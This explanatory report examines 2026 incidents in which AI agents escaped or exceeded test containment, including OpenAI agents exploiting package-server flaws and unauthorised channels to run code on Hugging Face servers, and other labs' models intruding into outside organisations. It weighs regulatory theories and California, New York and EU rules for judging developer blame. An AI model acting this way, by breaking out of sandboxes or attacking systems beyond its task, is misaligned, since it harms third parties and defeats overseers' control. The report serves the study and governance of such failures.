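# Telling inability from unwillingness when AI developers fail to contain their agents

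## What a containment failure is and why its cause matters

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools over many steps, with little human direction. Unlike a chatbot, which returns an answer and waits, an agent receives a goal, runs a command on a computer, reads the result and chooses the next command, and it may continue for hours. Containment means the technical and organisational measures that keep an agent's actions inside the systems the developer intends it to use. A containment failure occurs when an agent acts on systems outside those limits, whether it broke out or somebody left access open.

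In 2026 several AI developers and one government testing body disclosed failures of this kind. Anyone deciding how to respond has to ask why each failure happened. The developer may have been unable to contain its agents, chosen not to pay for containment, misread an unclear rule, or failed to act on a danger its own staff knew about.

### Agents, sandboxes and tests without safeguards

Developers train and test agents in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as virtual computers in the cloud that carry out the model's actions and restrict what those actions can affect. Training needs a sandbox because reinforcement learning has an agent attempt tasks repeatedly and rewards the attempts that score well, including some that do so by means nobody wanted. It is better for those attempts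 to happen on a disposable machine. Testing needs a sandbox too, because an agent with free use of the internet may look up the answer to a test, and the developer then learns little about its skill.

A completely sealed sandbox would be easier to defend but useless for many tasks. An agent that writes software has to install packages, the ready-made components that other programmers publish. OpenAI provided these through an internal package server that had its own connection to the internet. In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that its controls "balanced security and utility" according to its understanding of the threat at the time. Someone at the company chose that balance, and much of the argument about blame concerns such choices.

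Tests of hacking ability need more care than most. In a typical one, a capture-the-flag exercise, the agent must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Models sold to the public come with classifiers, separate programs that block requests and replies that look like prohibited hacking. Testers switch the classifiers off because, with them on, a low score might mean only that the classifiers work. The developer needs to know what the model itself can do to decide how strong the safeguards should be at release. Anthropic wrote in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that this practice is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained."

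The missing safeguards make a large difference. After its own incident, OpenAI tested how readily a model attacks infrastructure outside its task and found that attacks could become more than a hundred times rarer with the public product's instructions and software in place. OpenAI ran these experiments itself and calls them preliminary. Testers do not always remove every safeguard. The models in Anthropic's first three incidents had kept their safety training and lacked only the outer classifiers and monitoring.

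As Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out, the tests also favour persistence and ingenuity in getting round obstacles, and evaluators run them many thousands of times, so even rare behaviour will eventually appear. A developer is therefore running a model whose abilities it does not yet know, with fewer restraints than usual, on a task that consists of breaking into systems. Containment has to prevent harm that the classifiers would otherwise help prevent.

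Containment has three layers. Isolation limits which machines, networks and accounts the agent can reach. Monitoring means that people or programs watch what the agent does, preferably while it is doing it, and raise an alarm when it does something it shouldn't. Authority to stop a run means that a named person or an automatic rule has the power to end the test when an alarm is raised, and that it is clear when they should use it.

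The layers can fail separately. In one hacking exercise, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents open internet access, so they were not isolated from the outside world. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agents began acting against real targets on 25 July, and the institute's general security monitoring detected strange traffic on 28 July. AISI had no monitor for the test itself. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alarm.

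### The incidents of 2026

The programmer Simon Willison keeps a running list, *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (2026), of cases in which a hacking test turned into a real attack. In the best known, OpenAI's agents used previously unknown flaws in the package server to reach the internet, ran their own code on 41 servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research systems. Anthropic's Claude models broke into three organisations from a test environment belonging to a partner firm, Irregular. Neither company knew that the environment had a live internet connection. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth intrusion, and it emerged in October that its agents had filled in visa forms on a State Department website. Meta reported that one of its models had hacked another company, also from an Irregular environment.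 Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during a test by Irregular. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of its 122 runs, including an attempt to slip malicious code into a public software project. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) separates the Meta and Anthropic cases, which began with configuration errors, from OpenAI's, in which an agent found its own way out. AISI's case fits neither description because the institute had deliberately opened the connection.

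### Two mistaken diagnoses

Governments have begun to respond. In *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report that the US administration became more active after the incidents involving government systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the attorney general of Alabama had already subpoenaed OpenAI in August. The right next step for these authorities depends on the cause of the failure, and they could mistake inability for unwillingness or unwillingness for inability.

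One mistake is to punish inability. Suppose a developer wanted to contain its agents and spent what a careful firm would spend, but failed because of a flaw in purchased software that even the vendor had not found. That developer would learn nothing from a fine that it had not already learned from the incident.

One could fairly reply that nobody forced the developer to run the test, and that a fine might persuade the next one to wait until it has better containment. This reply is stronger if Ajeya Cotra, who works at the independent AI evaluation organisation METR, is right. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she calls it a "losing battle" to focus only on securing test environments, because the agents will be much more capable in six months. A developer that accepts this and carries on anyway has made a choice. Even if it couldn't contain the agent, it could have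 avoided the harm by not running the test, so its inability excuses less than it first seems to.

The greater harm of punishing inability is probably that regulators would hear about fewer incidents. When Anthropic published its first account, it had reached two of the three organisations its models had broken into, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic found the intrusions by reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. That review missed a fourth case, according to KSL's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*, and Anthropic found it only through a far larger search, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. How many incidents come to light depends on how hard the developer looks, and penalising every incident found, whatever its cause, gives developers an incentive to look less.

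However, developers may stay silent about failures even without the threat of a fine. Google knew of its three intrusions in July but confirmed them only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked. Its explanation, which Willison quotes, was that the model had not harmed the companies and had stopped each time it determined that the target was real. So a regulator that promised leniency would remove one reason for concealment but leave others in place.

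The opposite mistake is to help or excuse a developer that could have prevented the failure and chose not to. A firm might have a working monitor but turn it off for some runs to save computing power. After an accident, the firm claims that nobody could have foreseen it, and the regulator responds with technical guidance and a year to comply. The firm keeps what it saved, and its competitors can see that those who paid for the precaution are now at a disadvantage.

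Precautions can be burdensome enough to tempt a developer in a race to put them off. Anthropic reports that in the spring of 2026 it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. OpenAI writes that its repairs after July came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research." Both companies have an interest in stressing the sacrifice, but even if they overstate it, the burden is large enough to be a reason for delay.

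A regulator cannot avoid the two mistakes simply by reading what developers publish. An unwilling firm has every reason to describe itself as unable, and the records that would settle the matter are in its own hands. OpenAI did bring in METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to study its agents' behaviour, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that it asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The first signs of trouble dated from the spring. (METR (2026) does credit OpenAI with handing over broader sets of transcripts later in the investigation.)

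Engineering custom can also make the cause of a failure harder to determine, even when the developer acts in good faith. Anthropic wrote its first account in the spirit of a "blameless postmortem", a review that describes an accident without assigning fault, so that staff will speak freely and the right repairs are made. This is a sensible way to fix a system, but even a candid and detailed report of this kind may never address what a regulator most needs to know, which is whether the developer was unable or unwilling to contain its agent.

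### Four causes, and the order in which to look for them

Researchers who study why firms break rules distinguish several causes, and four of them fit containment failures.

Inability means the developer lacked the knowledge, technology, staff or time to contain the agent, even if it wanted to. The unknown flaws in OpenAI's package server are an example, because a developer cannot patch flaws it doesn't know about.

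Unwillingness means that the developer could have prevented the failure and chose not to. The most familiar motive is cost avoidance, where the developer leaves out a precaution to save money, computing power or time. Another is principled disagreement, where the developer breaks a rule because it thinks the rule is unreasonable. For instance, a developer might think a hacking test without internet access is worthless because real attackers have the internet. AISI gave much the same reason for its own open connection, though it was following what it calls common practice in the field, not defying a rule.

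An ambiguous standard is a rule or commitment that competent readers acting in good faith could take to require different things. Anthropic attributes its open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. This cause fits if the arrangement between the two firms left it unclear who had to check the network, but not if the arrangement was clear and nobody checked. Anthropic has since asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify the configuration before each evaluation.

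In an organisational failure, the firm could have prevented the event and some of its staff had the necessary knowledge, but the firm's decisions did not draw on that knowledge. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents passing messages through an unauthorised channel and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand that this was happening or what it meant.

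One incident can have several of these causes, and OpenAI's probably did. Its isolation failed because of unknown flaws, and an early warning did not get through. The company also had monitors that read agents' written reasoning but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It says it had concentrated this monitoring on internal coding work, which does not settle whether it left out the tests to save money or by oversight. An investigator does better to ask about each layer separately than to label the whole event, because a developer may be unable to build stronger isolation but able to turn on a monitor.

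Commercial motive does not explain every containment failure either. AISI, a public body with no model to sell, also had one. It admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. This is only one case, and public bodies also have deadlines and budgets, but it should make investigators slower to infer greed from a missing precaution.

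Four questions sort the causes, and they work best in this order:

1. Was there a clear duty to contain the agents? If competent people could honestly have read it in different ways, the standard itself is part of the cause.
2. Could the developer have prevented the failure with what was available at the time? If it could not, and had no good reason to call off the run, the evidence points to inability.
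3. What did the developer know, and who inside it knew? Knowledge that never reached the people with power to act points to organisational failure.
4. Did leaving out precautions save money or time? A saving points to cost avoidance if the duty was clear, the precaution was available and the people in charge knew of the danger. Where they knew all this and saved little, principled disagreement becomes the likelier explanation, especially if the firm had argued against the rule beforehand.

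The question about money comes last because almost every omitted precaution saves someone money. An investigator who starts with it will therefore find a motive in almost every case, including failures that no developer could have prevented.

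## What research says about why firms break rules

Regulators were arguing about whether firms could not or would not obey the rules long before AI agents existed. In the late 1970s, the political scientists Robert Kagan and John Scholz and their assistants put the question to American officials responsible for food, workplace safety, trucks, air pollution, nursing homes and housing, and to managers at steel foundries, oil refineries, car plants, dairies and blood banks. They also went with inspectors on some of their daily rounds.

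Most of the people they met held one of three theories about why firms break rules, usually without stating it. Some thought a firm breaks a rule whenever doing so is profitable. Others saw the firm as an opinionated citizen that generally obeys the law but will refuse a rule it finds unreasonable. A third group blamed incompetence: managers didn't know what the rule required, or gave the right orders and never checked that anyone followed them. An official's theory also determined the remedy. Firms that break rules for profit call for deterrence, meaning penalties large and likely enough to outweigh what they save. Firms that object to a rule call for negotiation, and incompetent firms need teaching.

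Kagan and Scholz did not choose their agencies and firms systematically, and they did not claim that the answers were representative. Their interviews show how the people they spoke to explained violations, but do not show how common each cause was.

### Why the wrong explanation backfires

Calculation alone did not fit what air-pollution inspectors saw at three large refineries in one California county. They visited each refinery almost every day, so none could expect to escape notice. Yet the refineries' violation rates differed sharply, and their dealings with the agency ranged from cooperation to resistance. Compliance may have cost some refineries more because they may have differed in age and equipment, but it is hard to explain the whole difference by the odds of getting caught.

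Kagan and Scholz concluded that enforcement based on any one theory of why firms break rules does harm when a violation has a different cause. For example, the US traffic safety regulator required new truck braking systems despite evidence that they were unreliable and might even cause accidents, apparently because it distrusted industry's arguments. A court struck the rule down in 1978. In California, environmentalists who had taken over the state's air board abolished the industry committee that gave it technical advice and pressed local officials to enforce the rules more formally. Companies responded with political opposition and legal challenges, often pointing to real technical flaws in the board's rules.

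A calculating firm benefits when a regulator mistakes it for one that objects to the rules or is incompetent. It can prolong negotiations while it keeps saving money, and it learns nothing new from training. If a firm's managers have lost track of what happens in their own plant, a fine may get their attention, but they still won't know what to repair, and they may start hiding problems. In *Compliance as the Interaction between Rules and Behavior*, van Rooij and Sokol list more effort to evade detection and more shifting of blame among the possible effects of punishment.

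Regulators still have reasons to stick to one theory of why firms break rules. An official in charge of California nursing homes told Kagan and Scholz that his inspectors had to treat every visit as a potential prosecution, because a change of staff could turn a good home into a bad one within a couple of weeks. That policy guards against the worst homes but antagonises the others.

Principled disagreement is probably the hardest of these explanations to establish, since a firm can break a rule to save money and then persuade itself that the rule was unreasonable, a tendency Kagan and Scholz recognized. What the firm does about the hazard is better evidence than what it says about the rule. In the 1970s, the federal workplace safety agency often demanded that factories redesign their machines when respirators or ear plugs would, in theory, have protected workers about as well for much less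 money. A foundry that refused the redesign but bought respirators and made sure people wore them would be acting on its stated view, whereas a foundry that did neither would only be saving money. Similarly, if an AI developer dismisses sealed sandboxes as unrealistic, an investigator can check whether it watched its connected tests more closely to make up for the open connection.

A sincere objector can still be wrong. Workers often left off the protective gear because it was inconvenient, which is one reason the agency wanted the machines themselves changed.

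Kagan and Scholz used "incompetence" to cover both inability and organisational failure, which need to be distinguished in an AI incident. Organisational failure can also be mistaken for calculated rule-breaking. Firestone skipped some tests on a new line of tyres, apparently in part because sales officials wanted to get the tyres on the market before foreign rivals took more customers. Kagan and Scholz count the case among corporate blunders. The sales officials had a commercial motive, but that is weak evidence that the company as a whole weighed the benefit of skipping the tests against the risk.

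### What a good record proves

Scholars of international law had a similar debate about states. In *On Compliance* (1993), Chayes and Chayes argued that governments seldom set out to break a treaty. They attributed most apparent violations to ambiguous wording, limited capacity, and the time it takes to change an economy or a society.

Their best case for limited capacity rests on the difference between refraining and acting. Any state, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but to keep a promise to cut sulphur dioxide it must pass laws, hire inspectors and change the behaviour of power companies and drivers. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of these chemicals, as it required. A group of experts found that most of the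 others were developing countries that could not report their use without technical help.

A rule may require an AI developer to do something, such as contain an agent, or to refrain from acting, for example by calling off a test. How much inability excuses a violation therefore depends on which kind of rule the developer broke.

Ambiguity is harder to assess than lack of capacity, because a rule can be truly vague and a party can still exploit it. A 1972 treaty on missile defence required the United States and the Soviet Union to place early-warning radars along the edge of their territory. The Soviets built some as far as 400 kilometres from the border. It was debatable whether that counted as the edge, and the Americans let it pass. The next radar, at Krasnoyarsk, stood some 700 kilometres inside the border. The Soviets maintained for years that it was there to track objects in space before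 they admitted the breach. Some observers suspected that they had used the vague wording to build the earlier radars and find out how much the Americans would tolerate.

Chayes and Chayes, who wrote as lawyers, preferred to call ambiguity, incapacity and delay "defenses" rather than causes. The accused party raises a defence, which succeeds only if that party acted in good faith. The word suits an AI investigation because it will usually be the developer who claims it was unable to contain its agents.

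The obvious support for Chayes and Chayes's view is that states mostly keep their treaties, though they face little punishment for breaking them. Chayes and Chayes thought the general level of compliance was impossible to measure, and treated states' readiness to comply as a working assumption. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has hurt the music. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which cut rehearsals by 75 per cent, and fifteen in a district that cut none. The orchestras make about the same small number of mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility that her own orchestras switched to easier pieces.

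States choose which treaties to sign, and few will sign one they expect to break. Downs and colleagues think the measure that matters is an agreement's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They model two countries that each start with a tariff of 100 per cent and agree to lower it. Either can gain for a while by raising its tariff again, but the other then punishes it by suspending the agreement for a number of periods. The deal holds only if the cheater loses at least as much from the punishment as it gained by cheating. In their example, the threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a tariff cut of 5 per cent. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefits of the deal, so the punishment has to get longer. Even a threat to end cooperation for good cannot sustain a cut of more than about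 37 per cent.

Some famous agreements look shallow by this measure. SALT II, a nuclear arms agreement between the superpowers, allowed the number of weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Most of the reduction in ozone-depleting chemicals came before the Montreal Protocol was ratified. States cheated more on treaties that required more of them. The Washington naval treaty of the 1920s limited the size of warships, and Japan later built the *Yamato* 95 per cent heavier than it had announced. Neither vague wording nor a lack of capacity explains that discrepancy.

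Both camps cite oil tankers as evidence. Until 1978 the rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and discharges ran from three to more than thirty times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect. Supporters of the cooperative approach credit transparency, because a missing tank is much easier to spot than a discharge in mid-ocean. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could now also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its owner around $20,000 a day. Because easier detection and heavier penalties arrived together, the case cannot show which of them improved compliance.

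Downs and colleagues do not prove that violators are usually unwilling. They admit that their argument loses its force if states seldom have much to gain by cheating on treaties, and they had no direct way to measure how often states do. Their narrower finding is that a good compliance record is little evidence of commitment unless one knows how much the rule demanded. This is very useful for AI, where each developer writes and publishes its own safety framework, a document describing how it assesses severe risks and what safeguards it will apply. A developer that follows its framework perfectly may be strongly committed or may have set itself easy requirements, and an outsider can tell which only by estimating what the developer would have done anyway.

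### Separating the causes with data

European Union law offers a way round part of this problem, because every member state has to follow more or less the same rules. In *Obstinate and Inefficient*, Börzel, Hofmann and colleagues (2010) used more than 6,300 violations of EU law to test three accounts of why some states break it more than others. One account stresses enforcement and what a state stands to gain or lose by defiance, another stresses the capacity to comply, and the third stresses legitimacy, which comes closest to principled disagreement. They tested each account separately and then in combination.

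In *Why Noncompliance*, Börzel (2021) recalls spending two years coding cases by hand from the annual reports of the European Commission, which polices EU law. The cases did not add up to the totals in the same reports. A Commission official eventually offered to provide cases from its internal database if Börzel set the hand-coded data aside. The resulting dataset now covers 1978 to 2017. Börzel counts reasoned opinions, the formal notices that the Commission sends when a first letter has not settled the matter, and also relates them to the number of chances each state had to break a law. Börzel compares these counts with each state's voting power in the EU and the quality of its bureaucracy.

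Power and bureaucratic capacity both affected how well states complied with European law. Powerful states were the most likely to violate it, and small countries with efficient bureaucracies complied best. Comparing Britain, then still a member, with Italy helps to separate the two factors. They had similar political weight, but Italy's bureaucracy was far less efficient and Italy complied much less. This evidence suggests that inability and unwillingness both lead to more violations, and one state can have both problems. It would therefore be a mistake to ask whether states in general are unable or unwilling to comply.

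The data don't show which condition produced a particular violation, however, and that is what an investigator has to decide. A reasoned opinion records a violation that the Commission found and chose to pursue. Van Rooij and Sokol warn that enforcement figures may therefore change because of better detection or new priorities, even if behaviour stays the same. The measure of capacity is also flawed, because governments decide how much to spend on their bureaucracies. A state that declines to hire enough inspectors will be counted as unable to comply, although its inability results from its own unwillingness to hire them. A developer that never recruited a team to secure its sandboxes would raise the same doubt.

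Ambiguity is no easier to isolate as a cause of violations. Börzel notes that states accused of breaking EU law usually argue that the law doesn't apply to their case, or that the Commission has misunderstood what it requires. Some surely believe their own argument, but counting violations doesn't reveal which states do and which are using it as an excuse.

How a state behaves after it is caught may be more revealing. According to Börzel (2012), Portugal tends to settle its cases quickly, while Italy and Belgium drag theirs out, sometimes even after the European Court of Justice has ruled against them twice. A state that breaks the law often but repairs the breach as soon as it is caught looks more like one that struggles to comply than one that refuses. This is an inference, though, and Belgium complicates it. Belgium has far less weight in the EU than Italy, so power can hardly explain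 why it holds out, and its delays could come from slow administration rather than unwillingness.

### Opportunity and repeat offenders

Besides the rule-breaker and the rule, criminologists consider the situation. *The Criminology of Regulation* (Simpson and van Rooij, 2026), a review of recent work, describes the opportunity view, which grew out of research on ordinary crime. It holds that an offence needs a motivated offender, a worthwhile target and the absence of a capable guardian. A guardian is anyone whose presence or objections make the violation harder, such as a regulator, a business partner or a customer. The guardian must be in a position to notice the violation, be able to act, and think that acting is worth the cost and risk.

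Van Rooij and Sokol treat capacity and opportunity as separate mechanisms. Capacity is what a firm is able to do to comply, and opportunity is what its circumstances allow it to get away with. *Building Better Compliance*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, gives an example of reducing opportunity. When the United States introduced unleaded petrol, it prohibited drivers and station attendants from putting leaded fuel into the new cars. It also regulated the size of pump nozzles so that the leaded nozzle would not fit these cars. The nozzle rule made the violation awkward to commit, though it did not change anyone's motives or abilities.

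In Anthropic's first three intrusions, Anthropic, Irregular and the organisations that the models entered could each in principle have acted as guardians by raising the alarm. The lack of a capable guardian helps to explain how an open connection could go undetected for so long, but it does less to explain why somebody left it open. The opportunity view identifies more people to question, but because it assumes a motivated offender, it cannot by itself distinguish a careless developer from one that was cutting costs.

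Criminologists have also followed firms over time, beginning with Edwin Sutherland. In 1949 he published the legal histories of 70 of the largest American companies, which showed that violations were common and that some firms offended often enough to count as habitual offenders. Marshall Clinard and Peter Yeager later examined the actions that 25 federal agencies took against 477 of the largest manufacturers in 1975 and 1976. They found many repeat offenders, especially among the biggest companies. Simpson and van Rooij describe a review of 33 long-term studies in which a small number of firms seemed to account for a disproportionate share of the detected violations. Some of this pattern may be an effect of size, because large firms do more things that a regulator can object to and attract more scrutiny. Still, the findings show that rule-breaking is not mainly confined to small and struggling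 businesses.

A single violation is weak evidence about a firm's character, because violations can be common. Two decades ago the US Environmental Protection Agency picked three important rules and inspected several hundred randomly chosen facilities, so the results were not limited to cases that enforcers happened to pursue. *Building Better Compliance* reports that about 35 per cent of facilities were breaking the hazardous waste rule and slightly more than 60 per cent were breaking the water pollution rule.

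An investigator can learn more from a series of breaches than from one, particularly if they are of different kinds. Simpson and van Rooij describe a study of whether Dutch firms that handle dangerous chemicals each tended to break the same sort of rule. It found very little specialisation between 2007 and 2021. That fits a general cause inside the firm, such as its attitude to safety, better than a string of separate misunderstandings. If a developer's sandboxes, access controls and incident reports had all failed, an investigator would have reason to suspect a general cause there too.

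### From states and small firms to AI developers

For AI developers, these findings can suggest which causes to look for and what evidence would separate them. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, far too few for the kind of statistics that Börzel and colleagues used, so the findings cannot supply odds that a given developer was unwilling.

Of the explanations for rule-breaking, limited capacity changes meaning the most when applied to AI developers. A developing country that could not report its use of ozone-depleting chemicals lacked trained staff and equipment that other countries already had, and the treaty organisation could arrange help. Leading AI developers can usually hire the staff and buy the equipment, but they may lack knowledge that nobody has yet, such as how to contain a model whose abilities they are still measuring. Teaching is the traditional remedy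 for incompetence, but in such cases few people are qualified to teach. Even AISI, one of the public bodies best placed to advise, failed to contain its own agents.

Simpson and van Rooij summarise a six-decade history of two polluting plants in the Netherlands, a steelworks and a chemical factory. It repeatedly found that the companies knew more than the officials who supervised them, that the two sides designed the rules together, and that the economy depended on the polluters. All three could happen with AI. The European finding about power is relevant here because, although an AI developer has no vote in a council of ministers, a government that relies on its models, or hopes to, may hesitate to press it hard.

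Principled disagreement may well be more common among AI developers than among small firms. The refineries that Kagan and Scholz visited employed full-time pollution engineers who were quite willing to dispute the limits for particular pollutants and the scientific studies behind them. A dairy or trucking firm would seldom have had such staff. AI developers employ many of the leading specialists in their field, so when one of them calls a containment rule misguided, the objection deserves to be considered on its merits. But the same expertise makes it easy to produce a respectable argument for whatever the company prefers to do.

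*Building Better Compliance* describes a survey in which researchers asked plant managers about a penalty that the Environmental Protection Agency had imposed on a firm in their own state and industry. Only about 40 per cent had heard of it. This finding probably does not carry over to leading AI developers, because there are few of them and they watch one another closely. Anthropic, for example, began searching its own records because OpenAI had disclosed an attack. A leading AI developer whose agents escaped in the same way after July 2026 would therefore find it much harder than a plant manager to claim that it had not heard the warning.

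## First question: was there a clear duty to contain the agents?

A developer that knew of the danger can still claim that no rule required it to act. An investigator can test this claim by checking the laws in force on the day of the failure, the developer's published promises, and its contracts with outside testers. Any escape breaks a rule that requires a result, such as keeping the agent inside its sandbox, but a developer can comply with a rule that requires only a precaution, such as using a sandbox, even if the agent gets out.

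Instead, the American state laws on advanced AI mostly require large developers to write down their own precautions and follow them.

### What California's law requires

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, so it applied during that summer's incidents. According to the copy in AGORA, an online archive (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework that describes how they approach ten subjects.

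Several of the ten are closely related to containment, including the risk from a developer's internal use of its own models, the review of safeguards before extensive internal use, and the response to serious incidents. But none of them requires a developer to keep agents inside a test environment. The developer has to describe its approach and may choose a weak one. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill "very light-touch".

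However, a developer must follow the framework it publishes. Failing to do so is a violation in its own right, for which the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty. Under SB 53, then, whether a developer had a clear duty to contain its agents depends mostly on what the developer wrote in its framework.

Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Late amendments removed these assessments from public disclosure and made the summaries confidential, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Outsiders therefore can't check them, but an investigator who obtains the summaries will learn what the developer told the state before the incident. A developer that never assessed its test environments would have nothing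 to summarise and would have to explain how that fits the approach in its framework.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, about how the developer manages it, and about whether a large developer is following its framework. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A firm that wrongly assured the public that its hacking tests were sealed off from the internet could therefore still violate the law, even if it believed what it said, if it had never checked.

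SB 53 does not require developers to publish a report when they give an unreleased model to a testing firm such as Irregular. They must publish one before or when they deploy a new model, but giving a model to someone else mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment under the law.

### A hack that injures nobody

Suppose an agent breaks into an outside company during a test and copies some data, but nobody suffers physical harm. SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, and defines the term in four clauses.

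One covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), or their alteration or theft, but only if death or bodily injury results. It therefore does not cover this hack. The omission of property damage looks deliberate, because SB 53's whistleblower protections have their own version of the clause that includes it.

Another clause covers a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. The developer did lose control of the agent in the ordinary sense, but nobody was injured, so this clause doesn't apply either.

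A further clause covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of several listed kinds of conduct, which include a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The hack was that kind of conduct, but it did far too little harm. It would be a strained reading to extend the clause to any harm, however small, from conduct that might have ended in catastrophe, since a risk of losing a billion dollars has hardly materialised when the victim has lost a week's work. A fall in the victim's share price would not count towards the $1 billion, because SB 53 excludes lost equity value.

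The remaining clause covers deception and requires no injury. The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Exploiting a flaw in a package server subverts a control but isn't obviously deceptive, whereas falsifying a log would be. The exception for evaluations should not excuse an escape from a hacking test, because such a test is designed to elicit attacks on practice targets, not deception of the testers. A developer could reply that a test that rewards getting round obstacles was likely to elicit both. The developer is also the first to judge whether catastrophic risk has materially increased, and often nobody else has the evidence to question that judgement.

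This clause probably isn't met where somebody had left a connection open, as in Anthropic's first three cases, because the models had little to subvert. OpenAI's agents did defeat controls, so their case depends on whether they also deceived anyone. They passed messages through an unauthorised channel, which would matter here if they had used it to hide from their monitors.

A plain hack with no injuries is therefore probably not reportable in California, and Google's silence about its three intrusions from July to September may not have violated SB 53. But the definition determines only what a developer must report, so an incident outside it can still violate the developer's framework. An employee who is responsible for managing these risks and has reasonable cause to suspect such a violation may report it to the attorney general.

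### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same four-clause definition as SB 53, so the hypothetical hack would fall outside it too.

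New York's law differs from California's in two ways that would help an investigator. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle the ten subjects, which makes an empty framework harder to defend. They also have 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when they either determine that it has occurred or learn facts that would support a reasonable belief that it has. California counts from "discovering" an incident, so a slow firm might argue that it had discovered nothing until it finished its analysis, but that argument would be weak in New York.

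Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the same kinds of critical incident, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a 72-hour limit that also starts from facts supporting a reasonable belief. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the duties to have a framework and to undergo audits begin a year later. A developer therefore could not have broken a duty under either state's law in the summer of 2026.

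The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and they can use a code of practice with a chapter on safety and security to show that they comply. The code lists serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents even if nobody is injured, so the hypothetical hack is more likely to count there than in California. It is debatable how bad a breach must be to count as serious, and whether the rules cover a model that its developer has never put on the European market. METR's template for a framework of this kind, *Safety Security Framework* (2025), covers models that a developer builds or uses as well as those it sells.

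### What OpenAI had promised

OpenAI has published two frameworks with different commitments. The better-known *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous abilities into High and Critical levels and attaches safeguards to each. But in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI names that document as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU code.

The Frontier Governance Framework covers models that OpenAI has released, and "in some cases" internal ones, where the risk comes from a model getting round oversight. The closest it comes to a containment duty is a security measure listed under insider threats: "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default." Egress is outgoing network traffic. This is a promise to take a precaution. OpenAI took that precaution, so on the wording alone it can plausibly say it kept the promise, even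 though its agents got out.

The Preparedness Framework makes the strictest promise. It says that if a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI will halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The Frontier Governance Framework describes the same level of ability, which it calls Tier 3, in almost the same words, but it doesn't require a halt. Approval for continued development depends instead on whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

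OpenAI could therefore argue that the promise to halt was voluntary and that breaking it would not violate SB 53. A regulator could reply that OpenAI itself says the Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Governance Framework "together describe" its practices. Even if that reply failed, a misleading statement about the Preparedness Framework could still violate the law's ban on false statements, which covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk. The Frontier Governance Framework is undated, so an investigator would first have to establish when OpenAI adopted it.

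### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The relation between these documents was already an issue in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes this as the first launch the company was treating as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards." OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model belonged at that level, but the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking benchmarks, so OpenAI couldn't rule it out and treated the model as High as a precaution.

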